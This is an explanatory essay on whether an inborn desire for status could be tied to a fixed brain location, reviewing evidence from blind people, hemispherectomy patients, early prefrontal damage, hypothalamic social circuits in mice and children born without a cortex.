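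It seems unlikely that anyone taught the blind athletes all the movements they make when they celebrate. Yong (2008), in *Blind Olympic athletes show the universal nature of pride and shame*, allows that parents might teach a blind child to raise their arms in play, but thinks it very unlikely that they would teach the whole set, particularly the changes in the chest. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes similar evidence from much younger children. Ten blind and ten sighted children between six months and four years old made largely similar faces when, for example, an adult gave them a biscuit and then took it away.

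The displays therefore probably have an inborn basis, as Tracy still argues in *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*. But they are an imperfect guide to what people feel. The same article reports that Chinese champions showed less pride than American ones after beating their compatriots, but about as much after beating foreigners, so people evidently adjust the display to the audience. The displays are an even poorer guide to whether people desire status. An athlete who throws up his arms may be delighted to have won without caring much what the crowd thinks, and people who reach the Paralympics are unlikely to be typical in their ambition.

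The judo study is a weak test of the four kinds of address. It counts against any account in which the reaction to success depends on having seen other people react. It would also count against a marked spot in the visual cortex that needed visual content to work, but nobody has proposed one.

### Mind-reading regions stay where they are

A person can't care about another's opinion without some idea of what that opinion is. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel "theory of mind". In sighted adults, it reliably involves brain regions including the medial prefrontal cortex, which Izuma and colleagues linked to how others see us, and the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet.

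Sighted children get much of their early information about other minds from faces and gazes, so these regions might develop differently without sight. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) tested this in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*. Adults born blind lay in a scanner and listened to stories about either a person's beliefs or physical representations such as photographs, which can also be out of date or wrong. In a second experiment, the stories described beliefs that came from seeing or hearing, bodily sensations such as hunger, or events without people. The blind adults used the same regions as sighted adults, in similar places, and those regions again responded most to beliefs, even beliefs that came from seeing.

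The result greatly weakens Patel's objection. Blindness changes what the visual cortex does, but the regions most likely to represent a person's standing seem to keep their usual location and function. If genes had marked a spot in the medial prefrontal cortex, people born blind should want status as much as anyone else. Their desire for status would therefore fit all four kinds of address, including the fixed coordinate that Patel meant to challenge.

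Experience still affects how these regions develop. In *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023) compared 17 blind children and adolescents with 114 sighted ones. The blind children's responses were weaker, and no region passed the usual statistical threshold across the group. But when the researchers located the regions separately in each child, the blind children's were about as selective for thoughts as the sighted children's. The researchers suspect that the delay in development resolves during childhood.

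A similar delay appears in behaviour. In an earlier study that Richardson and colleagues cite, sighted children reliably understood at 5.1 years that a friend could hold a false belief about how a song would end, and blind children did so at 6.7. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, found that totally blind children aged 7 to 10 still scored lower than sighted children on false-belief tasks, and that the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. Language may matter more than sight, since deaf people who grew up without a full language do worse on such tasks even as adults, and improve as they gain access to one.

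Why the regions end up in the same places remains uncertain. In 2009, MIT News described it as an open question whether the organisation of these regions is fixed by genes or depends on other experience, such as language. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2024) concludes more generally that blindness changes how people represent sensations but leaves their concepts largely unchanged. Blind and sighted people hear much the same talk about beliefs, friends and reputations, so their similar concepts could come from similar learning. The brain could also represent these concepts in similar places because its long-range connections are similar in both groups, as seems to happen with the word area.

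### Has anyone seen a social reward move?

Nearly all the evidence on remapping concerns sensation, movement or language. The studies of blind people's social lives measured how they understand others and react to success, but a person can understand what others think without caring about it. None of this work directly measured whether a social reward had moved with a concept or stayed in its old place.

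An animal experiment could come closer. Suppose young ferrets have an inborn attraction to some sound that depends on the auditory cortex. Researchers could route vision into that cortex at birth and later offer the animals a choice of sights that had never led to food, warmth or company. If the reward is tied to a fixed patch of cortex, the ferrets should prefer the sights that activate the patch that would have responded to the sound. If they show no such preference, the reward must depend on something other than the patch's position. The researchers would first have to show that the attraction depends on the cortex, because a reaction that starts lower in the brain could survive the rewiring.

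## What do people living with one hemisphere show?

Hemispherectomy, which led Sutskever to abandon his guess, looks like a harsher test of the fixed-location hypothesis than blindness. A blind person's visual cortex loses its usual input but stays in place, while a child who has this operation loses half of the places in the cortex that genes could have marked. If one of the lost places made the child want to be admired, the operation should have removed that inborn desire.

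Sutskever believed that the lost regions move into the remaining hemisphere, but whether they do depends on what surgeons remove and what that hemisphere could already do.

### Who has the operation?

Surgeons operate on severe epilepsy when drugs can't control it, most or all seizures start in one badly damaged hemisphere, and the other looks healthy. *Functional hemispheric disconnection procedures for chronic epilepsy* (Schijns, Delev and colleagues, 2024), a consensus statement by European surgeons, describes the usual causes. A stroke around the time of birth can destroy much of one hemisphere. In hemimegalencephaly, one hemisphere grows too large, often because its neurons migrated to the wrong places. In Sturge-Weber syndrome, abnormal blood vessels spread over the brain's surface. Rasmussen's encephalitis, which affects about 2.4 people in a million, inflames one hemisphere until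 it wastes away.

Most patients are children, but adults have the surgery too. One study covered 48 operations on babies under three months old. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere of people after hemispherotomy* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) covered 26 patients in Bonn. Their median age at surgery was 11 and a half, and the oldest was 49.

The operation stops seizures in more than 90 per cent of patients whose epilepsy came from a stroke around birth, and in at least 60 per cent of those with hemimegalencephaly. Afterwards, patients are blind in one half of the visual field and have a weak arm and leg on one side, though many already had these problems before surgery. Most learn to walk independently, but fine finger movements on the weak side remain poor.

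The cause of the damage matters for Sutskever's argument because it affects when any reorganisation could have happened. After a stroke around birth, the healthy hemisphere may take over some functions years before surgery. A child with Rasmussen's encephalitis may have had two working hemispheres for several years before the disease began. So a scan after surgery can show where a function is now, but usually not where it was before or when it moved.

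### What surgeons remove and what they leave

In an anatomical hemispherectomy, the surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, and removes the lobes of the damaged side. Walter Dandy reported the first five human cases in 1928, all patients with brain tumours, and a surgeon named Krynauw published the first series of epilepsy patients in 1950. The operation stopped seizures, but fluid could build up in the skull, sometimes ten or more years later.

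In 1974 Theodore Rasmussen began leaving part of the hemisphere in place and cutting its connections, an operation called a functional hemispherectomy. Most centres now perform a hemispherotomy, which disconnects the hemisphere while removing very little tissue. The isolated cortex stays alive, but it receives nothing from the senses and can't move the body.

Sources disagree about whether surgeons remove the deeper structures. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, write that the anatomical operation often removes "all subcortical structures". Schijns and colleagues say it spares the basal ganglia, and *Modified hemispherectomy for infantile hemiparesis and epilepsy* adds that the thalamus stays too. According to UCLA Health, these structures are left in place because doctors don't generally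 think they cause seizures. The surgical sources are probably the better guide to the usual operation, but practice has varied. Krynauw left the thalamus but only the tail of the caudate nucleus, so his patients lost much of the striatum on that side.

| Structure | What usually happens to it on the operated side |
|---|---|
| Cortex | The surgeon removes it, or leaves some of it in place without connections |
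| Amygdala | The surgeon removes all or part of it |
| Striatum | It stays, but loses its input from the cortex on that side |
| Thalamus | It stays |
| Hypothalamus | It almost certainly stays |
| Brainstem | It almost certainly stays |

Surgeons using modern techniques take different routes, but they generally remove at least part of the amygdala. *Electrophysiological Sequelae of Hemispherotomy in Ipsilateral Human Cortex* describes a typical sequence, in which the surgeon removes the amygdala and hippocampus, then separates the cortex from the deep grey matter, the limbic system (structures involved in emotion and memory) and the other hemisphere.

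The entries for the hypothalamus and brainstem are inferred from where the surgeon cuts. Both structures lie close to the midline, and in the best-described technique the main cut runs along the outer side of the thalamus, so it should miss them. A patient who breathes unaided also has a working brainstem.

Every patient therefore keeps the cortex of one hemisphere, the amygdala on that side, and most or all of the brain's lower structures. This makes "half a brain" a misleading description when asking where social desires come from.

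### The map in the remaining half

Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere to surgery between the ages of three months and 11 years. Four had lost the right hemisphere and two the left. For comparison, the researchers scanned six healthy adults in the same way and used existing scans of another 1,482 people.

Participants rested in the scanner. Even at rest, activity in some brain areas rises and falls together, and these areas form a network. Researchers have drawn a standard map of these networks from many healthy brains. The version used in this study divides each hemisphere into 200 patches and groups them into seven networks, including ones for vision, movement and attention.

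The standard map fitted all six patients. Activity at a given point resembled the rest of its own patch most closely, then other patches in the same network, and then patches in other networks. Connections within networks were about as strong as in healthy people, but connections between networks were much stronger. Four of the six patients had between-network connections above the 95th percentile of the large reference group, and a fifth patient was above the 90th.

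The stronger links might help a single hemisphere cope, or they might be a sign that it is coping badly. In this small group, patients with greater cognitive difficulties tended to have stronger links, which slightly favours the second explanation, though the researchers drew no firm conclusion. The change doesn't seem to require a young brain, because Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found stronger links between all seven networks in a middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected a hemisphere that a stroke had damaged.

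The normal map is less surprising than it sounds, because most of these networks have matching parts on the left and right in healthy people. The remaining hemisphere already contained half of each of those networks, so very little had to move.

A normal map also doesn't show that the networks are doing their normal jobs. Bauer and colleagues looked at the default-mode network, which is active when people remember, anticipate or daydream. It includes the medial prefrontal cortex, the region that Izuma's group linked to how others see us. In the 26 hemispheres that were still connected to the body, the network did not differ significantly from that of healthy people. In eight isolated hemispheres where the original damage had largely missed the network, activity in the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, still rose and fell with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. The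 main difference was that activity outside the network fell less reliably when activity inside it rose.

In two patients scanned before and after surgery, a single network across both hemispheres became two separate ones, although in one patient the isolated network had partly faded five months later. In two other patients, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* found the usual networks in isolated right hemispheres that received only about 37 and 76 per cent of the normal blood flow. A conference abstract, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere after hemispherotomy*, reports that isolated hemispheres keep the general pattern, but with weaker links within networks and stronger links between them.

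An isolated medial prefrontal cortex can't receive information about what others think of the person, and it can't affect the person's behavior. If its network can still look so normal in a scan, a normal scan of a connected hemisphere is weak evidence about what a person thinks, and even weaker evidence about what they want.

### Watching a film with one hemisphere

*Reorganization of the Social Brain in Individuals with Only One Intact Cerebral Hemisphere* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) is more directly relevant to status. It covers three adults who had lost the right hemisphere and one who had lost the left. Two of the four also seem to have taken part in the 2019 study, judging by their medical histories and test scores.

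The four watched *Partly Cloudy*, a short animated film without speech, while the researchers scanned them. In healthy people, the film's scenes that make viewers think about what a character believes or feels engage the theory-of-mind regions, such as the medial prefrontal cortex. Its scenes of characters in pain engage a different network that includes the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the temporal and frontal lobes.

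The researchers took the standard positions of these regions from healthy viewers and located the same positions in each patient's remaining hemisphere. In all four patients, as in healthy people, activity in regions of the same network rose and fell together more closely than activity in regions of different networks. The remaining hemisphere showed this pattern even when a network normally spans both.

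One result hints that, in the woman who had only a right hemisphere, that side took on work the left usually does. In three of the four healthy comparison participants, two parts of the right medial prefrontal cortex were only weakly in step with the rest of the network when the researchers looked at the right hemisphere alone. In the woman, those parts behaved more like a normal two-sided network. But she is only one person. The weak result in healthy people may also partly reflect where the researchers looked, because they copied the right-hand positions from the left, where most of the original regions lay.

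All four scored in the average range on a test of perceiving and reasoning about emotions. On the questionnaires, each of the three without a right hemisphere had at least one unusual score, but two of these were for unusually high empathy. All four made small talk, followed instructions and laughed at the experimenters' jokes, and the researchers found them easy company. But all four also described some difficulty in everyday social life, such as having few friends or struggling to read non-verbal signals.

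Kliemann and colleagues concluded that the right hemisphere, which many researchers consider the more important one for emotion, "cannot be essential for socioemotional processing in any rigidly innate way". This is fair, but two of the three patients without a right hemisphere are weaker evidence for it, because they had their final operations at 15 and 20, by which time their social abilities had largely developed. The third had his at three months, so his case is much better evidence that a left hemisphere can develop these abilities mostly on its own.

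The tests covered mood, anxiety, empathy, an interest in rule-based systems and traits associated with autism, but none measured a desire for status. Having few friends could mean that a person doesn't much care for company, wants friends but misses social signals, or has a visible disability that puts other people off.

How the researchers chose participants matters even more. They accepted only people with normal intelligence who could lie still in a scanner and complete a long set of tests, and they excluded anyone with a history of autism or bipolar disorder. Because the study left out people with autism, it can show that good social functioning is possible after the surgery, but not how common it is. The four participants had IQ scores from 80 to 105, while the 22 patients in Bonn with a full IQ score had a median of 77, and only six of them scored 80 or more.

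### What moves, and where it goes

Language is the best example of a function that can change sides. Language areas and the word area are normally on the left, but they can appear on the right after a child loses the left-hand regions.

Liu and colleagues scanned three young people whose surgery had removed parts of the left hemisphere that normally include the word area. One had lost the whole hemisphere. In all three, the word area and two language areas, one frontal and one temporal, were on the right, roughly mirroring their usual places. In two of the three, activity in these areas differed between words and other things as clearly as it does in the corresponding left-hemisphere areas of healthy people.

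The third patient, a girl called TC in the study, provides rare evidence about when language areas can form. According to hospital records, her language was in the left hemisphere before her operation. When she was 13 years and 3 months old, shortly before surgery, a scan found no response to words in either of the two language areas on the right. A scan eight months later found a response in the frontal area, and the temporal area was responding by the time she was 15 years and 9 months old. Both responses were less specific to words than those of normal left-hemisphere areas. So language areas can emerge in the other hemisphere even in a teenager, though perhaps less well formed.

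The right hemisphere usually does more of the face recognition, but a single remaining hemisphere has to handle both words and faces. Liu and colleagues saw the two compete for space in the remaining visual cortex over time, which may partly explain why patients perform slightly worse. In their earlier study of 39 people who had hemispheric surgery in childhood, patients averaged 85 per cent on tests of telling one word or face from another, compared with 92 per cent for healthy participants.

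Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection*, looked for an explanation in the brain's responses. They studied nine patients who had only one intact visual recognition area, 12 whose surgery had spared these areas on both sides, and 21 healthy participants. Face-selective cortex responds less when someone sees the same face repeatedly, and its response recovers when a new face appears. This shows that the cortex distinguishes one face from another. The nine patients' responses were normal on this and every other measure the researchers tried, but they were worse than healthy participants at recognising faces and objects, though not words. The four adults who watched the film may be in a similar position, with networks that look normal and social lives that are harder than most people's.

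The right hemisphere may also lose some grey matter when it takes over language. In *Morphometrics of the preserved post-surgical hemisphere in pediatric drug-resistant epilepsy*, Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2026) compared the unoperated hemisphere of 32 young patients with the same hemisphere in 51 healthy people. Patients with an intact right hemisphere had less grey matter there than usual, mostly in frontal and temporal areas, while those with an intact left hemisphere had a normal amount overall. The researchers suggest that language moving to the right hemisphere may explain this. However, only eight of the 32 had hemispheric surgery, and the researchers scanned most patients only after their operations, so the difference may have existed before surgery.

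Some functions don't move to the remaining hemisphere. *Stimulus- and Neural-Referred Visual Receptive Field Properties following Hemispherectomy* (Halbertsma, Haak and Cornelissen, 2019) describes a 16-year-old girl who had her left hemisphere removed when she was three. She had recovered her speech well enough to be bilingual, but she could see nothing to the right of where she was looking. Each hemisphere's primary visual cortex normally maps the opposite half of the visual field, so the surgery had removed her map of the right half. Thirteen years later, the remaining cortex devoted extra area to the centre of her view and showed other small changes, but it had not reorganised on a large scale, even though she would have benefited if it had. Other researchers have found maps of both halves of the visual field in a single hemisphere in some people, including people born without the other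 one, so how early the hemisphere is missing may matter.

Sutskever's description of these children is therefore only partly right. Most of their brain regions stayed where they were, because the remaining hemisphere had its own versions from the start. Language areas did appear in new places, but no new area took over processing for half of the visual field.

### Which kinds of address survive?

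These findings count most heavily against the idea that the desire for status depends on a single coordinate in one hemisphere. Three of the four adults who watched the film would have lost that coordinate if it was on the right, and the fourth would have lost it if it was on the left. Nothing in the researchers' description suggests that any of the four was indifferent to what others thought.

The early patients provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Krynauw wrote that disorders of behaviour and personality were a marked feature of the children he treated, and that after surgery he saw a "profound betterment in respect of mentality". If losing one particular hemisphere removed the inborn wish for status, doctors would probably have noticed by now that left-sided and right-sided patients differ greatly in how much they care about other people's opinions. The evidence is weak because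 children who stop having constant seizures may improve so much in other ways that nobody notices what they have lost.

The man who lost his right hemisphere at three months is the most useful case because he had almost no time before the operation to learn the value of being admired. As an adult, he reported high empathy and a very good mood. If the marked spot was on the right, he has lived nearly all his life without it. But he also had more than 20 years after the operation to learn that admiration is worth having.

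These patients' results are compatible with the other kinds of address, because each can exist in both hemispheres. They can't distinguish a mirrored coordinate from a position defined by connections, because the word area moved to the mirror-image region, but the language areas it connects to had moved to the right as well. A mirrored coordinate has one awkward consequence. When words move into the right hemisphere and take over some of the territory that faces would have occupied, any reward that genes had attached to that territory should begin to favour words. Nobody has reported a child who began to find print rewarding after surgery on the left hemisphere, but nobody seems to have looked.

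A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask patients to give up small amounts of money for applause, as volunteers in five countries have done, or scan them while they describe themselves in front of an audience. They could compare people who have lost the left hemisphere with people who have lost the right, and both groups with people who have similar epilepsy but have not had surgery. Bauer's group included 15 patients with left-sided damage and 11 with right-sided damage, so a study of a useful size looks feasible. Patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis would be especially useful to study, because some are old enough to take the same tests before and after surgery.

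### Early damage to the prefrontal cortex

Losing a much smaller piece of cortex can have far worse social consequences. Steven Anderson, Antoine Bechara and colleagues described two cases in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (1999). One was a woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months old, and the other was a man who had surgery for a tumour in the right frontal lobe at three months. Both seemed to recover well and grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally.

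As they got older, both patients lied and stole, and neither formed lasting friendships. Punishment had little effect on them. Their intelligence was normal, but in a card game they kept choosing from the packs that lost money over time. Their moral reasoning was childlike and mostly concerned how to avoid punishment. People who suffer similar damage as adults may also behave badly, but they can usually still explain what they ought to have done, whereas these two patients seemed never to have learned how they ought to behave.

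The woman's case fits what the hemispherectomy studies found. Her injury affected the prefrontal cortex on both sides, so she had no healthy matching region that could take over. This suggests that some prefrontal functions can't simply move to another part of the cortex, even when the damage occurs in infancy, so location matters more than Sutskever's objection allows.

The man's case is harder to explain. His damage was on the right, and he should have been better off than someone who had lost the entire right hemisphere at the same age. Kliemann and colleagues note that, more generally, surgeries that remove far less tissue can leave more striking impairments than they saw. One possible explanation is that damaged tissue disrupts the healthy side for as long as it remains connected, whereas a hemispherectomy cuts it off. Another is that Anderson and Bechara's team chose patients because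 they had serious social problems, while Kliemann's team chose people who were doing well. Other children with damage like the man's may have grown up without such problems and so never been studied.

It is also unclear whether either patient lacked a wish for status. A child who isn't moved by punishment may not care that adults are displeased, or she may care a great deal but be unable to keep their displeasure in mind when she sees something she wants to steal. The card game slightly favours the second explanation, because the patients also did badly when the stakes were money rather than other people's opinions.

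### The parts that surgery does not test

All of this assumes that the reward for being admired depends on a place in the cortex. The reward signal may instead come from the hypothalamus or the brainstem, as in Byrnes's theory. Hemispherectomy leaves those structures in place, so it would provide almost no evidence about where the signal originates. It would show only that one hemisphere can learn enough about other people to use the signal.

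Cases of people born with a single hemisphere support the same conclusion. In hemihydranencephaly, a very rare condition, one cerebral hemisphere is almost entirely missing at birth. After reviewing the known cases, *Hemihydranencephaly* concludes that one hemisphere connected to an apparently intact brainstem is enough for higher mental abilities to develop. These people never had a second set of cortical regions whose functions could move to the other hemisphere. But like every hemispherectomy patient, they had a brainstem, so their cases can't show whether a person would still want to be admired without the inborn circuits lower in the brain.

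## Do social drives start below the cortex?

Genes might build in a social drive through fixed circuits outside the cortex. Byrnes proposes that such drives start in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the steering subsystem. Genes largely wire this subsystem. It sends reward signals to the learning subsystem (mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum), which gets its content from experience. On this view, the wish for company starts in much the same place as hunger.

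The proposal keeps one part of Sutskever's guess, that genes mark certain neurons. But in the proposal, genes also specify what those neurons do, so they do the same job in everyone. Its weakness is that neurons like these can't recognise a colleague or a compliment.

### Why molecules work better as an address here

A developing neuron switches on a particular combination of transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes on or off. This combination determines what type of cell the neuron becomes and helps determine where it sends its fibres, which chemical messengers it releases and which ones it can detect. So the genes that define a cell type can also give it particular inputs and outputs.

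A small number of transcription factors can distinguish many cell types when used in combination. Thirteen factors, each either on or off, would allow 2¹³ = 8,192 types, though real cells don't use every combination.

The cortex has molecular cell types too, but they are less useful for this purpose. A cortical neuron's type may determine its layer and which distant regions it connects to, but not what it will come to represent. Two neighbouring cells of the same type might end up representing "colleague" and "bicycle". In the hypothalamus, a neuron's job seems to depend much more on wiring that its type specifies, so an address that picks out the cell also picks out its function.

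### Where the cell types are

If genes store detailed instructions below the cortex, those regions should contain many specialised kinds of cell. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. They sorted the cells into 4,998 types, 97 per cent of them neurons. For each small structure, they then counted how many of the types they could map were needed to fill 95 per cent of the mapped spots. By this count, the midbrain had the most types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla (the lower brainstem).

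For 93 per cent of the types, the researchers found a small set of genes that distinguished the type from all the others. The median set had three genes. Genes for neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use as messengers, were especially common in these sets.

A second atlas, published on the same day, supports this. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sorted about 4 million mouse cells into 5,322 types and found the most types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex and closely related structures take up 4 to 15 times as much space as other major parts of the brain but had only a moderate number of types. They also found 26 types that came mostly or entirely from one sex, most of them in the hypothalamus, the hindbrain and a few neighbouring regions, as you would expect if those regions contain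 inborn circuits for mating and parenting.

Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, cites the first atlas as support for Byrnes. He argues that a learning system can start with fairly generic wiring and a learning rule, whereas a system that teaches it needs many specific built-in parts. This is reasonable, but the number of cell types is only indirect evidence. Yao and colleagues found that the types in the hypothalamus and brainstem resemble one another more closely than those in the cortex do, and they warn that some of their clusters may not be true types. Many of the cells control breathing, posture or blood pressure, so a mouse with no social instincts would still need them. The atlases show that there are many distinct cell types below the cortex that genes could target, but not that any of them are used for social rewards.

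Marblestone thinks much of evolution's innovation went into these lower regions, but Yao and colleagues suspect that the cell types there are ancient and have changed little, because they serve feeding, reproduction and other basic needs. If Yao and colleagues are right, a desire for prestige that evolved recently would have reused old cell types.

### A hunger for company

The best-described circuit for a social drive comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis* (2025), Liu, Rahman and colleagues separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time she spent with her sister afterwards. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

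The researchers recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, and found two groups of neurons. "Isolation" neurons became active when a mouse was alone, fell quiet as soon as another mouse joined her and started again when it left. "Reunion" neurons did the opposite. Neither group responded much to food, a mouse pup or being held up by the tail.

To test whether these neurons cause the drive, the researchers switched them on and off with light. Activating the isolation neurons made mice seek company even though they had been living in a group. The mice also avoided the chamber where they received this stimulation, so it was apparently unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons reduced the rebound after isolation. Activating the reunion neurons also reduced it, and mice preferred the chamber where they received that stimulation.

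About 80 per cent of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons. Others reach a midbrain area full of dopamine neurons, and dopamine rose in the lower striatum when the mice met. So the circuit has the parts an innate drive needs: an unpleasant state, something that relieves it, and a route to reward. The cells can also be identified by molecular markers. When the researchers targeted cells in this nucleus by a single gene, *Mc4r*, they got similar results in two strains of mice.

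The next experiments suggested that the circuit detects company through touch. Blind mice had a normal rebound, and so did mice that had spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters but not touch them. The researchers then offered isolated mice two tunnels, one of them lined with soft cloth. Mice from the more sociable strain preferred the cloth-lined tunnel, and after 30 trips through it they were less eager for company. Soft cloth reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and increased it in about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

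A mouse can therefore have an inborn drive for company without genes that describe company. The circuit responds largely to gentle touch, which in a burrow nearly always comes from another mouse. Turner accepted crude cues of this kind as an indirect influence on values. A drive that relies on such a cue can also go wrong, as when a cloth-lined tube partly satisfied it.

The other strain did not prefer the cloth, even after longer isolation. Touch may matter less to those mice, so we should be cautious about extending the finding to people. *Why we crave company* (Preston, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Kay Tye, who points out that people can feel lonely at a party and content alone in an office. Human loneliness evidently depends on how people see their company as well as on physical contact.

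### When a touch becomes social

A mating circuit in mice shows how a drive can give meaning to an ordinary touch. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) used light to activate certain neurons in the preoptic area of male mice. The mice began to sing and mounted whatever they touched, including females, other males, a toy mouse and a ball. They did this in the dark too, but not when the researchers had numbed their faces.

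The researchers then looked for the place where the drive and the touch come together. They recorded from 2,300 neurons in nine regions while a robotic arm brought an object up to the mouse's face. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40 per cent of the neurons fired more when the mouse had both the drive and the touch than when it had either alone. In the other regions, only 5 to 15 per cent did. Most of these thalamic cells did more than add the two signals together. If R is a cell's response, then

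R(drive and touch) > R(drive) + R(touch)

This makes the cell behave somewhat like a gate. Touch or the drive alone produces a weak response, but together they produce a strong one. Neurons in the hypothalamus create this effect by inhibiting other neurons that would otherwise inhibit the thalamic cells.

Males with silenced thalamic cells still showed interest in females, singing and investigating as usual, but only one of the seven mounted, compared with all seven controls. In recordings from freely moving males, the cells responded much less to the same female just after ejaculation than just before it. Activating the cells made males more likely to mount a female but never made them mount an object.

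The neurons in this part of the circuit detect contact and don't have to identify a mate. The mating drive makes the mouse respond to that contact sexually. A drive for admiration could conceivably work similarly, with an inborn state changing how a person responds to an ordinary smile or glance. But the mouse still needs other information, probably smell, to enter the mating state at the right time, and nobody knows what would play that role for admiration.

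### Care, attack and defeat

Mice also groom cagemates that are in pain and lick their injuries. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced this to hypothalamic neurons that release the hormone vasopressin into the amygdala. The amygdala cells that respond to vasopressin connect to the midbrain's dopamine area, which makes helping rewarding enough for the mouse to repeat it. A circuit below the cortex can therefore make another animal's condition matter to a mouse. However, Byrnes places the amygdala in his learning subsystem, so this circuit crosses his dividing line.

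Aggression is more closely linked to status. According to *Central neural circuits and their associated mechanisms of inter-organ crosstalk*, a June 2026 review, some neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus are active both when an animal attacks and when it watches a similar attack. If the hypothalamus can respond to a fight between other animals, its social inputs go beyond touch. The review also argues that fixed circuits alone cannot explain how flexibly animals behave in different situations.

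Experience can also change these circuits. A mouse that loses a single fight afterwards avoids the winner. The Scientist's *Mapping the neural circuit of social avoidance* describes how Dayu Lin's group at New York University traced this avoidance to a hypothalamic circuit that the hormone oxytocin helps to modify. Some learning about who is dangerous therefore seems to happen in the hypothalamus itself, so calling it "fixed" is only roughly right.

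Upbringing also affects social drives. *Extended amygdala orchestrates social motivation in socially isolated mice* (Grammer, Dryer et al., 2026) found that long isolation made young mice more fearful of others and less motivated to approach them. It linked the loss of motivation to a pathway from a region near the hypothalamus to the lower striatum. Dulac's adult mice, by contrast, sought more company after a few days alone. An inborn social drive can evidently weaken, or be outweighed by fear, if an animal grows up without normal social contact.

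### What survives without a cortex?

The mice in all these experiments had a cortex, which could have contributed to their behaviour. A more direct test is to see which social behaviour remains when the cortex is missing.

Rats still play after researchers remove their cortex soon after birth. Sergio Pellis and colleagues reported in 1992 that these rats play-fight about as often as normal rats but are worse at choosing defensive moves that suit their age. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported in 1994 that rats without a cortex invite play much as other rats do, although they pin each other less often. The drive to play therefore seems to start below the cortex, while the cortex improves how the animal plays.

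In 1981 Michael Murphy, Paul MacLean and Sue Hamilton removed the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, from newborn hamsters. The hamsters still grew up to play and to care for their young. But when the researchers also destroyed older tissue near the midline, including part of the hippocampus, play did not develop and mothers cared for their young less well. The lower circuits may therefore need this older tissue too, at least in hamsters.

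Some children are born with almost no cortex. In hydranencephaly, usually the result of damage before birth, fluid fills most of the space where the hemispheres would be, while the brainstem is often largely intact. The neuroscientist Björn Merker described such children in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), after reading thousands of messages between their carers and spending a week with five families whose children were between 10 months and 5 years old. The children smiled and laughed, and cried or arched their backs when unhappy. They responded differently to familiar people than to unfamiliar ones, and a parent's play could take a child from smiles to giggles to great excitement.

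Alan Shewmon, Gregory Holmes and Paul Byrne had reported similar behaviour in four children aged 5 to 17 with little or no cortex (*Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, 1999). The children could tell familiar people from strangers, took part in social exchanges and had favourite music.

Both reports make it plausible that pleasure in another person's attention starts below the cortex, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Most children with hydranencephaly have some remaining cortex, and it is hard to show that this tissue does nothing. Parents may read more into a smile than an outsider would, and Shewmon's group chose their four cases because the children were unusually responsive. Recognising a familiar person also requires learning, so whatever remained of these brains could do more than carry out fixed reactions.

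Neither report contains any sign of a concern with status. A child who laughs when her mother sings is enjoying attention, which is much simpler than wanting to be admired. The cases fit the idea that the lower brain produces simple social pleasure and that a desire for status also needs a cortex.

### Faces at birth and hens at hatching

For genes to attach a reward to other people, some part of the brain must detect people before it has learned what they look like. In 1975 Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu showed simple drawings to 40 newborns whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow one with the same features jumbled.

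John Morton and Mark Johnson explained this in 1991 with a two-part theory. An inborn mechanism, probably in the superior colliculus, directs the baby's gaze towards anything with roughly the layout of a face. The cortex then learns about faces from what the baby looks at. As evidence, they noted that babies stop following face-like patterns this way after a month or so, when the cortex seems to be taking over control of the eyes.

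Researchers dispute both parts of the inborn mechanism. Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns prefer many patterns with more detail in the upper half, even patterns that don't look like faces. The bias may therefore not be specific to faces, though it would still draw a newborn's attention to faces in a cot.

The case for the colliculus is also uncertain. Marco Buiatti and colleagues (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten newborns and found signs that the cortex already responds more to face-like patterns. In 2024 Gongchen Yu and colleagues reported that neurons in the superior colliculus of adult monkeys respond more to faces within 40 milliseconds, faster than the face areas of the cortex. But when the team switched off the part of the thalamus that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the colliculus lost this preference and nearly all its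 visual responses. So the colliculus seems to depend on the cortex for this information in adult monkeys. Newborns may differ, because their visual cortex is immature.

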